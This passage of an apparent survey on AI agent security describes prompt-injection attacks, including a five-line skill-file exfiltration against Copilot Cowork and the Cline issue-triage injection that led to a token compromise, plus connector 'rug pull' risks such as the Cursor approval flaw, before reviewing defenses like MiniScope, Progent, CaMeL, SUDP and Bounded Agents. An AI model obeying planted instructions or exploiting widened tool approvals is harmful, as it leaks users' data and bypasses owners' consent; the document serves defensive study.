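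A confirmation would have shown a message the user was sending to themselves. The user could have spotted the problem only in the full contents, including the image addresses, and Copilot Cowork didn't display the malicious part even when the user opened the action's details. PromptArmor considers the risk part of the product's design and reports no fix. It suggests that administrators limit which files users can download, although this also prevents some ordinary work.

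### How often injection succeeds against current models

Copilot Cowork completed PromptArmor's attack, which takes five lines of planted text, in all five trials. It normally switched between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the same lines also worked when PromptArmor selected Opus 4.7, the more advanced of the two. If the trials were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the attack's success rate is 48% to 100%, and even 48% is alarming for such a short attack.

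This figure doesn't measure how often attacks succeed in general, because it describes one attack that researchers had already made to work. The planted lines were also harder to resist than a line in an invoice, because they were in a skill file, which the agent is supposed to follow. In Trajectory Labs' broader test of newer Claude models, almost no attacks succeeded, even without automatic review. Both results can be true, since a model can resist nearly everything in a prepared set of scenarios and still fail every time against one attack tailored to a particular product.

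A low average also gives less protection than it seems to, because attackers can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* independent attempts succeeds is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Repeated attempts against one agent aren't fully independent, because a trick that fails once will probably fail again. The calculation fits better when an attacker sends the same email to many businesses.

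### Attacks on real victims

EchoLeak and the other leaks described so far were demonstrations by researchers. There is less evidence of real attacks, but some exists. Google searched a public archive of web pages for planted instructions and, according to SecurityWeek, found pranks, attempts to influence search results, text meant to keep AI agents away, helpful guidance and some malicious attempts. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, July 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments. Both findings show that people are planting such text, but not that agents obey it.

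An attack on Cline, a coding agent, reached real users in February 2026. Cline's developers used Claude to sort issues in their public GitHub repository. Willison (2026) reports in *Clinejection* that the workflow started whenever anyone opened an issue, and that its approved tools let Claude run shell commands and read and write files. The developers had in effect given Claude standing permission to run commands, even though anyone with a GitHub account could supply its input.

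According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, an unknown attacker reportedly obtained credentials for publishing Cline's software by combining prompt injection in this workflow with a weakness in how GitHub's automation stores temporary files. On 17 February somebody used a valid publishing token to release an unauthorised version, which installed another AI agent, OpenClaw, on the computers of people who hadn't asked for it. Cline, which described OpenClaw as non-malicious, revoked the token and deprecated the release the same day.

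Because of the list of approved tools, Claude would have run commands without asking for confirmation. Even if Claude had asked and shown the command, it might have looked like routine setup, and a developer would have had to be available whenever a stranger opened an issue. A narrower permission would have been more practical, because sorting issues requires only reading them and perhaps adding labels, neither of which needs a shell.

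## What happens when a connector changes after approval

Suppose the business owner has set the tool that saves invoices to "Always allow". A month later, the company behind the file store adds an optional input, `share_with`, so an agent can save a file and share it in one step. The tool keeps its name and the agent's old calls still work. The owner agreed to private copies in a folder, but the same approval may now let the agent share those files with anybody. That depends on what the assistant attached the approval to.

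### What an approval is attached to

An assistant can record an approval under the connector's name, a tool's name, or a fixed copy of the tool's definition, including its description and inputs. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes attaching the approval to a signed version of the definition instead.

| The approval is attached to | Example | What can change without a new request |
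|---|---|---|
| The connector's name | The code editor Cursor before version 1.3 | The program behind the name |
| A tool's name | The code editor VS Code | The tool's description, inputs and behaviour |
| A fixed copy of the tools and inputs | Custom connectors in ChatGPT workspaces | The tool's behaviour |
| A signed version | ETDI | The tool's behaviour |

*SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) surveyed eight products that use the Model Context Protocol, including developer kits and a security scanner. It determined how six of them handle a tool whose inputs widen, and none of the six required a new approval. The documentation for the other two, Claude Desktop and Cursor, described no such check. In Claude Code, users' accumulated allow-rules also match tools by name.

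Desktop Commander lets an agent run commands on a computer. In version 0.1.34, its command tool accepted a command and a time limit and rejected anything else. Version 0.1.35 also let the agent choose the shell, the program that interprets the command. A user who had written a rule about safe commands for one shell could no longer rely on it, because the same text may do something different in another shell.

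Developers usually check that an update is backward compatible, meaning that old calls still work. Let *A* be the set of calls the tool accepted when the owner approved it, and *A*′ the set it accepts now. The update is backward compatible if

*A* ⊆ *A*′,

but the owner's approval covers every possible call only if

*A*′ ⊆ *A*.

Adding `share_with` meets the first condition but fails the second. Ameur and colleagues narrow the second condition to inputs that carry authority, such as those that determine where data goes or how a command runs. They also count default values, because a changed default can alter what a call does when the agent omits the input.

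A comparison of 604 releases of 39 public servers from January 2025 to September 2026 found that 412 of 580 backward-compatible changes to tools widened at least one input or allowed new ones. Most of these were probably harmless, such as adding an option for the number of results. At least 76 added or widened an input that carries authority, and these came mainly from a few servers.

### Six weeks of changes in Claude and ChatGPT

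PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* tracked both companies' connectors from mid-May to the end of June 2026. Of 2,517 connectors, 931 (37%) changed in some way.

| Change | Count |
|---|---|
| Tools added to existing connectors | 1,686 |
| Tool descriptions rewritten | 1,127 |
| Tools whose inputs changed | 664 |
| New OAuth scopes requested | 86 |
| Read-only connectors that gained tools that write | 21 |
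| Existing tools reclassified from read-only to able to write | 12 |

The 21 read-only connectors are the clearest case of an approval that no longer matches what the user agreed to, but they are only 0.8% of the total. Rewritten descriptions are harder to judge. The model uses a tool's description to decide when to call it, so a new description could lead the agent to use an approved tool in situations the user hadn't considered. But many rewrites presumably only clarify the wording.

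PromptArmor sells software that monitors connectors, so it has an interest in making changes look alarming. The nine minutes in its title is an average over the whole catalogue, which works out to about 6,700 changes in six weeks, or fewer than three per connector. But the 37% may be too low for connectors that were there from the start. The two directories grew from 1,442 connectors to 2,468 during the study, so many of the 2,517 probably joined partway through and had less time to change.

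PromptArmor also counts 283 connectors that "began to inject custom instructions into the model's context". These instructions are not necessarily malicious. OpenAI's *Plugin UI changelog* shows that ChatGPT only started reading them in May 2026, as a feature for explaining how a connector's tools work together. The feature still carries some risk. The Aleph connector, for example, includes an instruction to submit feedback whenever a tool gives a poor result, and PromptArmor points out that this feedback could include sensitive data from the user's work.

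Dropbox changed in several ways at once:

| Dropbox connector | First day | End of study |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | 8 | 24 |
| Tools that can write | 3 | 10 |
| Tools marked destructive | 0 | 4 |
| OAuth scopes | 0 | 8 |
| Instructions for the model | No | Yes |

In ChatGPT, "Always allow" covers an app's supported future actions, so someone who chose it when Dropbox had eight tools may have approved some of the other sixteen without seeing them.

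These figures describe the connector's listing, though, and a change in the listing doesn't expand the permissions of a token Dropbox has already issued. If the user's token covers only reading, a new tool that deletes files won't work until the user goes through the consent screen again. If the token already covers writing, the new tool could work immediately.

OpenAI's *Updated Box, Notion, Linear, and Dropbox apps*, an announcement from April 2026, shows how much the information users get about a change depends on the service. The updates added new actions to all four apps. Dropbox's seven scopes included separate ones for writing and sharing files, so its consent screen could show users both. Notion's list read "no scopes", so although users might have had to reconnect, no scope could show them that the new version could do more than the old one.

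The announcement also casts doubt on PromptArmor's count of zero scopes for Dropbox on the first day. If the count refers to the ChatGPT app, the listing probably just hadn't declared its scopes yet.

### A malicious switch and the Cursor flaw

PromptArmor's examples look like ordinary product growth. Companies add features, and few customers would want a file connector that never gained the ability to create folders. In a rug pull, by contrast, the user approves a harmless tool, and then its maker, or an attacker who has taken over the maker's server, changes it to do something the user would have refused.

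A flaw in Cursor made this kind of switch possible in 2025. Programmers who work on a project together often share its configuration files, and in Cursor these could include entries for MCP servers. Each entry had a name and a command that started the server on the programmer's computer. Cursor asked for approval the first time it found an entry. In *CVE-2025-54136*, Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) found that Cursor then stored the approval under the entry's name and didn't check whether the command had changed.

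Anybody who could edit the shared file could replace an approved command with a harmful one. Cursor would run the new command on a colleague's computer, without requesting approval, each time the colleague opened the project. The attack didn't involve the model, so it didn't depend on prompt injection.

Charikov and colleagues at the security company Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July 2025. It affected Cursor 1.2.4 and earlier, according to MITRE's official record, *CVE-2025-54136* (2025). Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. The release notes didn't mention the flaw, but Check Point's tests confirmed the fix. Any change to an entry, even an extra space, now triggers a new approval request.

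The fix checks the entry strictly, but it can't detect changes in the program or server behind it. For example, an entry that starts the latest version of a program stays the same when the program's maker releases an update. The tool definitions that a server sends after it starts are also separate from the entry, and Cursor's documentation doesn't explain what happens to approvals when those definitions change.

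An ordinary update that expands what a connector can do can also help an attacker, even if the maker has no bad intent. Ameur and colleagues staged a case in which an update let a reporting tool send reports to more addresses. A message in the agent's inbox then asked for the reports to go to an outside address. The test showed that the approval given before the update would have let the call through. It didn't measure how often a language model would obey such a message, because they used a script in place of a model.

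### Rules for new and changed tools in ChatGPT

Workspace administrators in ChatGPT can choose in advance what happens to actions that an app adds later. According to OpenAI, this choice appears when they have picked a custom selection of the app's current actions. If Dropbox supported the control and only added tools, the three options would have had the following effects during PromptArmor's study:

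| Setting | New Dropbox tools switched on |
|---|---|
| Enable all new actions | 16, of which 7 can write |
| Only enable new read actions | 9 |
| Disable new actions | 0 |

The control also keeps permissions granted at the outside service separate from the assistant's setting. If an administrator approves wider scopes there, the new actions stay off in ChatGPT until the setting allows them. Some apps don't support the control.

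The middle option depends on labels that the connector's developer supplies. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* require developers to mark each tool accurately as read-only or not, and an automated review can flag mistakes. If the review missed a wrong label, the option could switch on a tool that writes. Even a correctly labelled search tool can leak private data through its queries. And because the option covers newly added actions, it may not catch an existing tool that gains the ability to write, as 12 did in PromptArmor's study.

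OpenAI is stricter about custom connectors in a workspace. ChatGPT keeps a "frozen" copy of the tools and inputs that the administrator approved. If the owner's file store were a custom connector, ChatGPT wouldn't offer `share_with` to the model until an administrator had reviewed and published the update. The administrator sees changes to existing tools marked against the old version, and new tools are off by default. However, ChatGPT doesn't tell administrators that an update is waiting, so they may find out only when calls begin to fail.

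Connectors in ChatGPT's public directory used to work in a similar way. OpenAI's *Submit plugins* says that developers had to submit a new version for review before the published tools could change. OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* now describes a continuous review, in which OpenAI periodically compares the server's tools with the published definitions. New tools become available once they pass automated checks, and a changed tool keeps its old definition until the new one passes. ChatGPT removes a tool as soon as a scan detects that it is no longer on the server.

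This helps users who would never read a list of changes, and the checks may catch a tool with obviously malicious instructions. But the checks can't determine whether a particular user still agrees. A tool that deletes files may be legitimate even though the owner would never have approved it.

OpenAI also requires a new submission, as a separate plugin, if a connector moves to a different host, so a developer can't quietly point an approved listing at another company's server. But the code on the approved server can change at any time, because OpenAI stores only the tool definitions and sends every call to the live server. The same was true under the earlier process, according to a reply in *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. The reply explained that submission locked the list of tools but not the code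 that handled the calls.

### Anthropic's default and fresh consent for scopes

Under the `always_ask` default for MCP tools on Anthropic's developer platform, all 16 new Dropbox tools would have needed approval to run. Developers can also set a trusted server's whole toolset to `always_allow`. Any tool the server adds later would then run without approval.

Exceptions for individual tools cause a different problem, because the platform identifies each tool by the name the server reports. An exception for the save tool would presumably still apply after the tool gained the `share_with` input. Leaving the tool on `always_ask` is safer, because the owner could see the new input in the approval request. For Claude's own apps, Anthropic's guide doesn't specify whether a setting for a category of tools also applies to tools added later.

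The outside service can also require fresh consent for new scopes. Web browsers use the same principle when they disable an extension whose update adds a permission. Asking for consent again works well when a connector moves from reading to writing and the service has separate scopes for each.

Asking users for approval only when a connector requests new scopes misses every change that fits within the old ones. In PromptArmor's study, connectors added 1,686 tools but requested only 86 new scopes, or about one for every 20 tools. Slack, Brex and Dropbox appear to account for 57 of the 86. Many of the new tools therefore probably used access that users had already granted. A request for new scopes also usually arrives when the user wants to get a connection working again and is unlikely to read it carefully.

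### Signed versions of a tool

ETDI, the proposal by Bhatt and colleagues, would extend MCP so that a tool's definition can't change unnoticed. It works as follows:

1. The tool's provider writes a definition that contains the name, description, inputs, outputs, version number and required permissions, and signs it with a private key.
2. The assistant checks the signature with the provider's public key. If the check fails, the assistant can hide the tool or warn the user.
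3. The assistant compares the version number and a hash, a short fingerprint of the contents, with those the user approved. It asks again if the version is newer, or if the contents have changed under the same number.
4. If the user agrees, the assistant stores the new version, hash and permissions.

This would catch the `share_with` update, a rewritten description and an imitation of a well-known tool. An attacker who took over a provider's server but didn't have its signing key couldn't publish a new definition. Providers and assistants would both have to adopt the system, though, and somebody would have to distribute the keys and keep them safe.

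A new request for every version also adds to approval fatigue. Ameur and colleagues calculated how many requests different rules would have produced for existing tools in their 604 releases:

| When the assistant asks again | Requests |
|---|---|
| After any change to the definition | 2,004 |
| After any change to the inputs | 1,197 |
| When the inputs may have widened | 645 |
| When old calls may stop working | 617 |

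The last rule is nearly useless for security, because it accepts all 412 backward-compatible changes that widened a tool. Ameur and colleagues' own rule, in the third row, stops all 412 and triggers 28 more requests. It triggers about a third as many requests as a rule that covers the full definition, but it ignores descriptions, so an attacker could rewrite one to mislead the model without triggering a request. Ameur and colleagues didn't test how many of the 645 requests users would consider worthwhile.

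### Changes that the definition doesn't show

Bhatt and colleagues illustrate the rug pull with a wallpaper tool whose provider changes the server so that the tool also uploads the user's financial documents. The tool keeps its name and version number. A signature on the tool's definition proves who published it but not what the server does when the tool is called. ETDI can also include a hash of the formal description of the interface behind the tool, which would reveal some changes of this kind. But if the provider doesn't change that description either, the hash stays the same and the assistant doesn't prompt the user to approve the tool again.

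In Ameur and colleagues' staged tests, every rule, even the strictest, missed a change in behaviour when the inputs stayed the same. Zhou and Zhang argue that a tool needs a new assessment if it starts forwarding data to another service, even if its name and inputs are the same. But the user's assistant may have no way to detect that the tool has started forwarding data.

Version changes made without harmful intent can have the same effect. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) compares two versions of GitHub's MCP server that both accept a request to create a repository when the request specifies only a name. Version 1.3.0 makes the repository public, while version 1.4.0 makes it private. If the operator went back to 1.3.0 because of a fault, a call that an agent had prepared for 1.4.0 could create a public repository. In DBHub, a database connector, version 0.22.2 let a call change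 data even in read-only mode, and version 0.22.6 rejected the same call. The update made the tool safer, but users of the older version had approved a read-only mode that could change data.

Users also can't rely on public records to find out what a tool could do on the day they approved it. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) examined 8,900 servers with more than one version in the MCP registry, the public list of servers. The registry keeps past versions of each server's description, software packages and web addresses, but not of its tool definitions.

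Agents can avoid some of these surprises by stating important inputs explicitly. When the call to GitHub's server specified a private repository, both versions treated it as private. This protects against a changed default, but not against a server that ignores the input.

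## Checks outside the model that narrow what an agent may do

Planted text, a vague request or an updated connector can each lead an agent to make a tool call that the owner didn't want but that the token and the assistant setting both allow. An automatic reviewer may catch the call, but the reviewer is also a model and sometimes misses one. Several research groups therefore use ordinary code to allow or deny each call by comparing the tool's name, and in some designs its inputs, with limits set before the call. If the limit on messages names only the accountant's address, text in an invoice can't make the code accept another one, because the code doesn't interpret the invoice.

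An instruction in the agent's prompt, such as "always ask before deleting", doesn't offer the same protection as a check outside the model. Muruaga (2026) argues in *Bounded Agents* that the model can ignore the instruction or other text can override it, so the check has to run where the model can't reach it.

Setting the limits is the harder problem, because OAuth scopes are too coarse for the Friday task and few owners would write a page of rules for every request. The designs differ mainly in how they set the limits.

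### MiniScope: the smallest set of permissions that covers a plan

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) takes the limits from documentation that services already publish, which lists the API methods (functions that other programs can call) each OAuth scope permits. It treats one scope as broader than another if it permits all the same methods and more. Scope names can be misleading about this. In Google Calendar, `events.readonly` sounds broader than `events.public.readonly` but permits fewer methods.

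Many methods also appear under several unrelated scopes, as 24 of Google Calendar's 37 do. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call can then grant more access overall than necessary. Suppose a plan needs methods *a* and *b*. One scope permits *a* and four other methods, a second permits *b* and four different ones, and a third permits *a*, *b* and four more. The first two scopes are the narrowest for each call, but together they permit ten methods, while the third alone permits six.

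MiniScope therefore considers the whole plan at once. Let *x*ᵥ be 1 if it selects scope *v* and 0 if it doesn't, and let cost(*v*) be the number of methods that *v* permits. It minimises

Σ cost(*v*) · *x*ᵥ

on the condition that at least one selected scope permits each call in the plan. Scopes that the user has already granted count as selected, so MiniScope looks only for what is missing. A task then runs as follows:

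1. The agent drafts a plan of tool calls and submits it.
2. MiniScope works out the smallest sufficient set of scopes.
3. If the user hasn't granted all of them, MiniScope asks. The user can allow the missing scopes once, for this session or always, or refuse.
4. The agent receives a session token. MiniScope keeps the real credentials.
5. MiniScope checks each call against the granted scopes and forwards it with the real credentials only if it passes.

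Permissions for a session lapse when it ends, whereas access that an agent gains through step-up authorization normally stays.

MiniScope guarantees that every call that reaches a service falls within the scopes the user has granted, even if an attacker completely controls the model. In one example, a user asks the agent to reply to an email about an event, and the email tells the agent to delete the message afterwards. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, so MiniScope has to ask for full access to the mailbox, and the user can see that a reply doesn't need it.

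But MiniScope's guarantee is only as specific as the scopes. If the owner lets the invoice agent send mail, MiniScope will also let it forward a message to a stranger. Zhu and colleagues accept this because narrower limits would mean more requests for approval. They suggest limits on recipients as an optional extension.

The MiniScope tests used ten real services, including Gmail, Slack and Notion, but a language model wrote the user requests. Five other models received the same documentation and plans and had to choose the least permission needed. GPT 5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash found the best set in 70–83% of cases, and Qwen3-30B and Llama-3.1-70B in 20–34%. For tasks that involved several services, GPT 5's choices permitted 1.12 times as many methods as MiniScope's, and Qwen's 2.19 times. Current models would probably do better, but MiniScope's calculation added only a few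 percent to the running time, while asking GPT 5 added about six cents to each request that involved several services.

The same calculation showed that six connectors in ChatGPT and Claude requested more access than their tools needed:

| Connector in 2025 | Methods its access permitted | Methods under the smallest sufficient access |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Gmail | 50 | 32 |
| ChatGPT, Google Calendar | 12 | 5 |
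| ChatGPT, Notion | 32 | 13 |
| ChatGPT, Dropbox | 44 | 25 |
| Claude, Google Drive | 45 | 27 |
| Claude, Notion | 32 | 29 |

At the time, ChatGPT's Gmail and Calendar connectors offered only read functions, but their permissions also allowed changing and deleting data. Both companies have changed many connectors since, so these figures are better evidence of a common mistake than of how the products work today.

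Zhu and colleagues measured permissions, running time and requests for approval, but not whether tasks were completed. They argue that MiniScope doesn't affect ordinary tasks, because a harmless plan stays within what the user grants. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope asked for approval in 18% to 60% of requests, depending on the simulated user's habits. No real person answered the approval prompts, so the simulation can't show whether people would read them.

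There may be no single smallest set of scopes. Two sets can both be minimal without either containing the other, and which one counts as smallest then depends on how the designer measures cost. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that Zhu and colleagues use their cost model to choose and don't discuss whether the best set is unique.

A larger problem is that MiniScope finds the smallest permission for a plan the agent writes, and that permission may still be more than the task needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a tool with unnecessary privileges more than 30% of the time.

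### Progent: rules for each tool and its inputs

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, limit the inputs of a call as well as the tool. Each rule allows or forbids one tool under stated conditions. In simplified form and with invented tool names, the rules for the Friday task might be:

```text
allow search_messages   when received_within_days <= 7
allow open_attachment   when folder == "inbox"
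allow save_file         when folder == "invoices"
allow send_message      when to == "accountant@example.com"
```

Progent applies any "forbid" rules first, then the "allow" rules, and blocks every call that matches neither. By default, the agent receives the reason for a block and can try another way to finish the task. These rules block a message to a stranger even though the mail token would permit it.

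A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read any outside text. But the rules may have to change during the task. If a supplier sends a link to a shared file instead of an attachment, the agent needs a tool that the first rules left out. Progent handles this in four steps:

1. After a tool call, a model decides whether the rules might need an update. It doesn't yet see what the tool returned.
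2. If they might, the model reads the result and drafts new rules.
3. A solver, which is a program that settles logical statements, compares the calls that the old and new rules allow.
4. New rules that allow nothing extra take effect at once. Any others need approval.

If A(*P*) is the set of calls that the rules *P* allow, new rules *P*′ take effect automatically only when

A(*P*′) ⊆ A(*P*).

Ameur and colleagues use much the same comparison to decide whether an updated tool needs a new approval. Here, the comparison means that the agent's permissions can only shrink between approvals. An attacker's text may mislead the model that drafts the rules, but the solver will still detect any new recipient the draft allows.

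Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks with instructions planted in the data. GPT-4o acted as the agent and wrote the rules.

| Setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| First rules only, with no updates | 2.5% |
| Updates, with every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first rules and every expansion | 0% |

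In the third setting, which Shi and colleagues chose to represent a careless user, Progent approved every expansion, so the solver's guarantee gave no protection. The 1.0% therefore shows mainly that GPT-4o wrote good rules, even after reading planted text. On a second benchmark, ASB, the same setting cut successful attacks from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining attacks used tools with names and descriptions close to those of legitimate ones. Rules that people wrote with extra knowledge of the tools stopped them all.

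GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models resist more attacks without added defences. Against Claude Sonnet 4, 6.8% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded with no defence and 0.5% with Progent. The absolute gain from Progent would presumably be smaller still for current models, although researchers can still build attacks that succeed against them every time, as with Copilot Cowork.

Shi and colleagues report that agents with Progent completed about as many tasks as agents without it, or slightly fewer with some models. Agents completed more tasks when the rules could expand than when they stayed fixed. Only 6% of rule updates were expansions that would have needed approval, which should help limit approval fatigue.

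### Predicting what a user would agree to share

Rules that name a folder or a recipient are easy to write. A rule for whether a travel service may have the user's passport number or employer is harder to write, because people disagree about what to share and an agent keeps encountering new kinds of data. Wu and colleagues try to predict whether the user would allow the data to be shared.

Unlike the others, Wu and colleagues' system uses a model to make the decision. The system would run in the software around the agent, where the agent's own model can't directly access it, and it leaves enforcement to other systems. Code could strictly enforce the model's predictions, including any that were wrong.

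The training data come from the 205 people in the study. Each answered 20 questions about sharing data, with the options to always share, share this time, refuse this time or never share. People chose "always" for 55.6% of requests about entertainment and 22.2% of those about finance. Among pairs of people who answered the same questions, 69.7% had similar preferences for at least 60% of the data.

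The system uses these patterns as follows:

1. It compares a user's past answers with other people's, much as an online shop recommends products, and predicts the missing ones.
2. It keeps only the predictions with low expected error, which cover 35% of requests.
3. It gives them to OpenAI's o3-mini together with the user's own past answers, age range, education and attitudes to privacy.
4. The model predicts whether the user would share the data and states how confident it is.

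Wu and colleagues tested this on 7,563 decisions from 181 people:

| Earlier questions from this user | Correct predictions | Refusals that it predicted as sharing | Sharing that it predicted as refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 30.6% | 34.3% |
| 1–4 | 77.7% | 25.4% | 20.9% |
| 4–16 | 85.1% | 15.2% | 14.8% |

The users had agreed to share in 5,244 of the 7,563 cases. A program that always shared would have been right 69.3% of the time, slightly more often than the system was without any history. It would also have shared everything that people wanted to keep private, so accuracy alone is a poor measure. Even with the full history, the system would have shared about 350 of the 2,319 items that people had refused to share.

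The test was easier than normal use in one respect, because it included only the answers "always" and "never" and left out all the cases where people wanted to decide again next time. Wu and colleagues also seem to have excluded the unneeded data they had added to some questions. If so, the results are weak evidence of whether the system would refuse a request for data that a task doesn't require, which is the kind of request a dishonest tool would make.

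To reduce errors, they propose automating fewer decisions. When the system acted only on its most confident predictions, 94.4% were correct, but these covered just 25.9% of requests, and the user would have to decide the rest. They also suggest excluding the types of data on which people differ most, such as account credentials. Some users are hard to predict. For one person whose choices varied widely between subjects, the system was right 49% of the time.

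The study didn't run any complete tasks. Its closest measure of how often the system would disrupt them is the 14.8% of cases in which the system would have withheld data that the user was willing to share. Each of those cases could stop a booking or lead to another question.

### CaMeL: where a value came from and where it may go

Progent can check that a message goes to a permitted address, but its rules don't record how the agent obtained the address. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, tracks this for every value. It builds on an idea of Willison's, which is to keep the model that plans the work away from text that strangers wrote. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which proposes an extension, describes the original design:

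1. A planning model sees the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of the language Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, a second model reads that text. This model can't call tools.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with the people who may read it.
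5. Before each tool call, short functions called policies examine the tool, its inputs and their labels, and allow or deny the call.

For the Friday message, the program might look like this, again with invented names:

```python
mail = search_messages(text="invoice", days=7)
summary = ask_reader("List amounts and due dates", mail)
send_message(to="accountant@example.com", body=summary)
```

A line planted in an invoice reaches only the second model, `ask_reader`. It can change the text in `summary`, but it can't add a search for contracts or change the address, because the program has already set the searches and the address.

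The labels matter when an input comes from untrusted text. Suppose the owner asks the agent to use "the address in the accountant's latest email". Even if the program is correct, somebody imitating the accountant could supply a false address. The label shows that the address came from an email, so a policy could block its use unless it also appears in the owner's contacts. Another policy could use the list of permitted readers to keep a contract from reaching anyone outside the business.

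CaMeL's structure protects the sequence of actions and its policies control where data can go, but neither ensures that the data is accurate. If planted text makes the second model report €900 instead of €9,000, the accountant receives the wrong figure in a message that passes every check.

Reports of CaMeL's performance on AgentDojo agree about security but differ on how much it limits the tasks an agent can complete. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks with comparable task performance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes a "comparatively modest utility cost" and much better security than simpler defences, such as removing tools that the task doesn't seem to need. Shi and colleagues object that CaMeL reduces the number of tasks an agent can do and requires changes to its internal design. Strict limits on data flow, in CaMeL and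 related systems, have reduced task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%.

How much usefulness an agent loses to these checks probably depends on how much of the work the planning model can foresee. A request such as "do the tasks in Alice's email" is difficult for CaMeL because the planning model can't read the email that lists the tasks. Progent could handle the same request by asking the user to approve more tools once the agent has read the list. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* predicts that the loss will shrink as models improve at planning and writing code. That improvement should help with complicated programs, but not when the steps appear only in an email the planning model can't read.

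### Tokens that can only become weaker

A main agent often needs to pass part of its access to a sub-agent. Macaroons are tokens designed for this. Anyone who holds one can add a limit, such as "only the invoice folder" or "until 18:00", but a later holder can't remove it.

They work through a chain of keyed hashes, which are short codes that nobody can compute without the key. The service creates the first code *t*₀ with its own secret key. A holder who adds the limit *c*₁ uses *t*₀ as the key for the next code:

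*t*₁ = HMAC(*t*₀, *c*₁).

The holder passes on *t*₁ and the list of limits but keeps *t*₀. A sub-agent that deleted *c*₁ would need *t*₀ to produce a matching code, and it can't calculate *t*₀ from *t*₁. The service has the original key, so it can recompute the chain and then check whether the request is within every limit.

Zhou and Zhang describe CAPMAS, a system that combines macaroons with scopes chosen according to the meaning of the task. The mathematics ensures that a sub-agent can't gain more access than it received, but it can't show whether the main agent passed on the right access. A main agent under an attacker's influence could give a sub-agent all of its own access.

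### Approval for one exact operation

A macaroon is still a token that the agent can reuse within its limits. In *SUDP*, Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026) propose that the agent hold nothing reusable. They cite an audit that found exploitable credential leaks in 520 of 17,022 add-on skills for agents.

In SUDP, a separate program called the custodian stores the owner's credentials in encrypted form. To send the summary, the agent describes the exact operation, including its inputs. The owner reviews and approves this description on a trusted device. The approval carries a signature over a fingerprint of the operation and a value that prevents reuse. It also supplies the key that the custodian needs to unlock the credential. The custodian then sends the message and returns only the result to the agent.

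If planted text changes the recipient after approval, the fingerprint no longer matches and the custodian refuses the action. Hossain and colleagues recommend linking approval to action, and the fingerprint does this cryptographically.

Yu and colleagues define seven security properties and prove that SUDP has six of them under standard cryptographic assumptions. The seventh, which protects a credential while it is in the custodian's working memory, requires special hardware. The protocol adds less than a millisecond to each call, not counting the time a person takes to approve it. SUDP ensures that the service performs what the owner approved, so an owner who approves without reading gets little benefit. Another agent may also give the approval, which would save time, but that agent would then need to be checked too.

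### Session budgets and a memory of earlier calls

MiniScope and Progent mostly check one call at a time. An agent that reads a contract and then sends a message can leak the contract, even if each call is acceptable on its own. Muruaga's Bounded Agents keeps a record of the session and checks each new call against it.

The owner or an administrator lists pairs of actions that may not occur together. If *X* is that list and *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ₋₁ are the actions so far, the system denies *aₙ* whenever

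{*aᵢ*, *aₙ*} ∈ *X* for any earlier action *aᵢ*.

The system can also forbid longer sequences of actions. Budgets set other limits for the whole session, such as the number of irreversible actions and delegations. With a budget of one irreversible action, the invoice agent could send only one message. A sub-agent's count includes what its parent has already used, and the sub-agent can't raise the limit. The system also compares each action with the task description that the user declared at the start.

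Muruaga's tests assumed that planted text had already misled the model, and inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one. In the AgentDojo benchmark, the system cut successful data theft from 75–100% to zero in all four kinds of task. It also blocked all 544 data-theft cases in another benchmark, InjecAgent. The comparison with the declared task reduced destructive actions from 38.6% to 4.0% and unwanted changes from 90.5% to 12.1%.

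Across 949 combinations of tasks and attacks, this protection reduced the share of completed tasks by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 points in the other. The check took 0.24 milliseconds or less for 99% of calls.

Muruaga proves that no forbidden combination can occur if the list is complete and the system decides on one call at a time. If the system checked a read and a send at the same time, neither check would account for the other action, and both could pass.

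The Friday task shows why a complete list is difficult to write. The agent reads private mail and then sends a message outside the business, a combination the owner would want to forbid, but a ban would also stop the summary. The owner could leave the pair off the list or use narrower categories, such as invoices and contracts, but somebody has to define those categories and label the data correctly.

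### Who writes the limits and who approves exceptions

The effect on one attack shows how much depends on the limits. Suppose planted text makes the invoice agent try to send its summary to a stranger:

| Design | Result |
|---|---|
| MiniScope | The message goes out if the owner has granted the scope for sending |
| Progent | The check blocks it if a rule names the accountant |
| CaMeL | The program has no such call |
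| SUDP | The owner sees the stranger's address and can refuse |
| Bounded Agents | The check blocks it if the list forbids reading private mail and then sending |

Progent's result depends on a model writing the accountant's address into the rule. If the owner asked only to "send the summary to my accountant", the first rules might allow any recipient until the agent had looked up the address. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that an ambiguous request can produce rules that are too broad. Their system lets an organisation add fixed rules that no task can override, such as a ban on messages to outside domains other than the accounting firm's. This division of work seems sensible, since the organisation writes a few important limits once and the model fills in the details of each task.

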